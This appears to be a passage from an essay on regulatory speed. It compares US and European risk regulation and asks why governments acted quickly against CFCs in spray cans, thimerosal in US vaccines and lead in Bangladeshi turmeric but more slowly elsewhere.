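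*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to Vogel and others, reports that only 5 percent of the sample showed a full reversal of the kind Vogel described. The United States and Europe had each been stricter about some risks. The United States, for example, took more precautions against mad cow disease, smoking and fine particles in the air.

The method has weaknesses. Hammitt's team recorded a tie when it could not find or compare the rules, which made differences look smaller, and it gave trivial and grave risks equal weight. It also compared laws as written, but a law can have little effect if it is not enforced, as the history of turmeric in Bangladesh shows.

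Nobody seems to have used a sample like this to compare sudden with gradual harm. Hammitt and colleagues separated risks of delayed illness from risks of immediate injury, but they compared Europe with America within each group. They did not record when anyone first became aware of each danger, so their data can't show how long governments took to respond. Comparing the two kinds of harm would also be hard because 55 of the 100 risks could cause both delayed illness and immediate injury. Still, if famous examples gave a misleading picture of Europe and America, they could be just as misleading about fast and slow poisons.

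### What the fast cases have in common

In three of these histories, governments acted quickly on one use or in one place and more slowly elsewhere. Each row of the table covers a single substance, so the danger can't explain much of the difference in speed.

| | Quick action | Slower action or none |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Spray cans | Refrigerators and foam |
| **Thimerosal** | Childhood vaccines in the United States | Multi-dose vaccines in poorer countries |
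| **Lead in turmeric** | Bangladesh after 2019 | Eastern India |

Cheap substitutes are the clearest common feature. Spray cans could use other gases, American clinics could afford single-dose vials, and turmeric needs no pigment. By contrast, refrigerator makers had to wait for new coolants, and poorer countries could not easily pay for more vials and cold storage. A cheap solution isn't sufficient, though, since Indian turmeric traders could leave out the pigment just as easily.

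It also helped that a few people could make the change. A handful of companies made nearly all the CFCs and vaccines, and one wholesale market in Dhaka influenced traders across Bangladesh. In India, responsibility is divided among the states, and inspectors seldom visited the places where workers polished the roots.

Officials in the fast cases already had the legal power they needed, which the Surgeon General did not have over leaded petrol in 1925. They also faced no opponent as determined as the Ethyl Corporation. Vaccine makers had little reason to defend a preservative, and although DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for years, it had many other products to sell. General Motors, similarly, no longer depended on lead when it adopted the catalytic converter.

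The fast responses were not consistently based on stronger evidence than the slow ones. The case against CFCs was still largely theoretical in 1978, and the case against thimerosal rested on a calculation that turned out to be misleading, whereas officials in Sri Lanka had hospital records of deaths.
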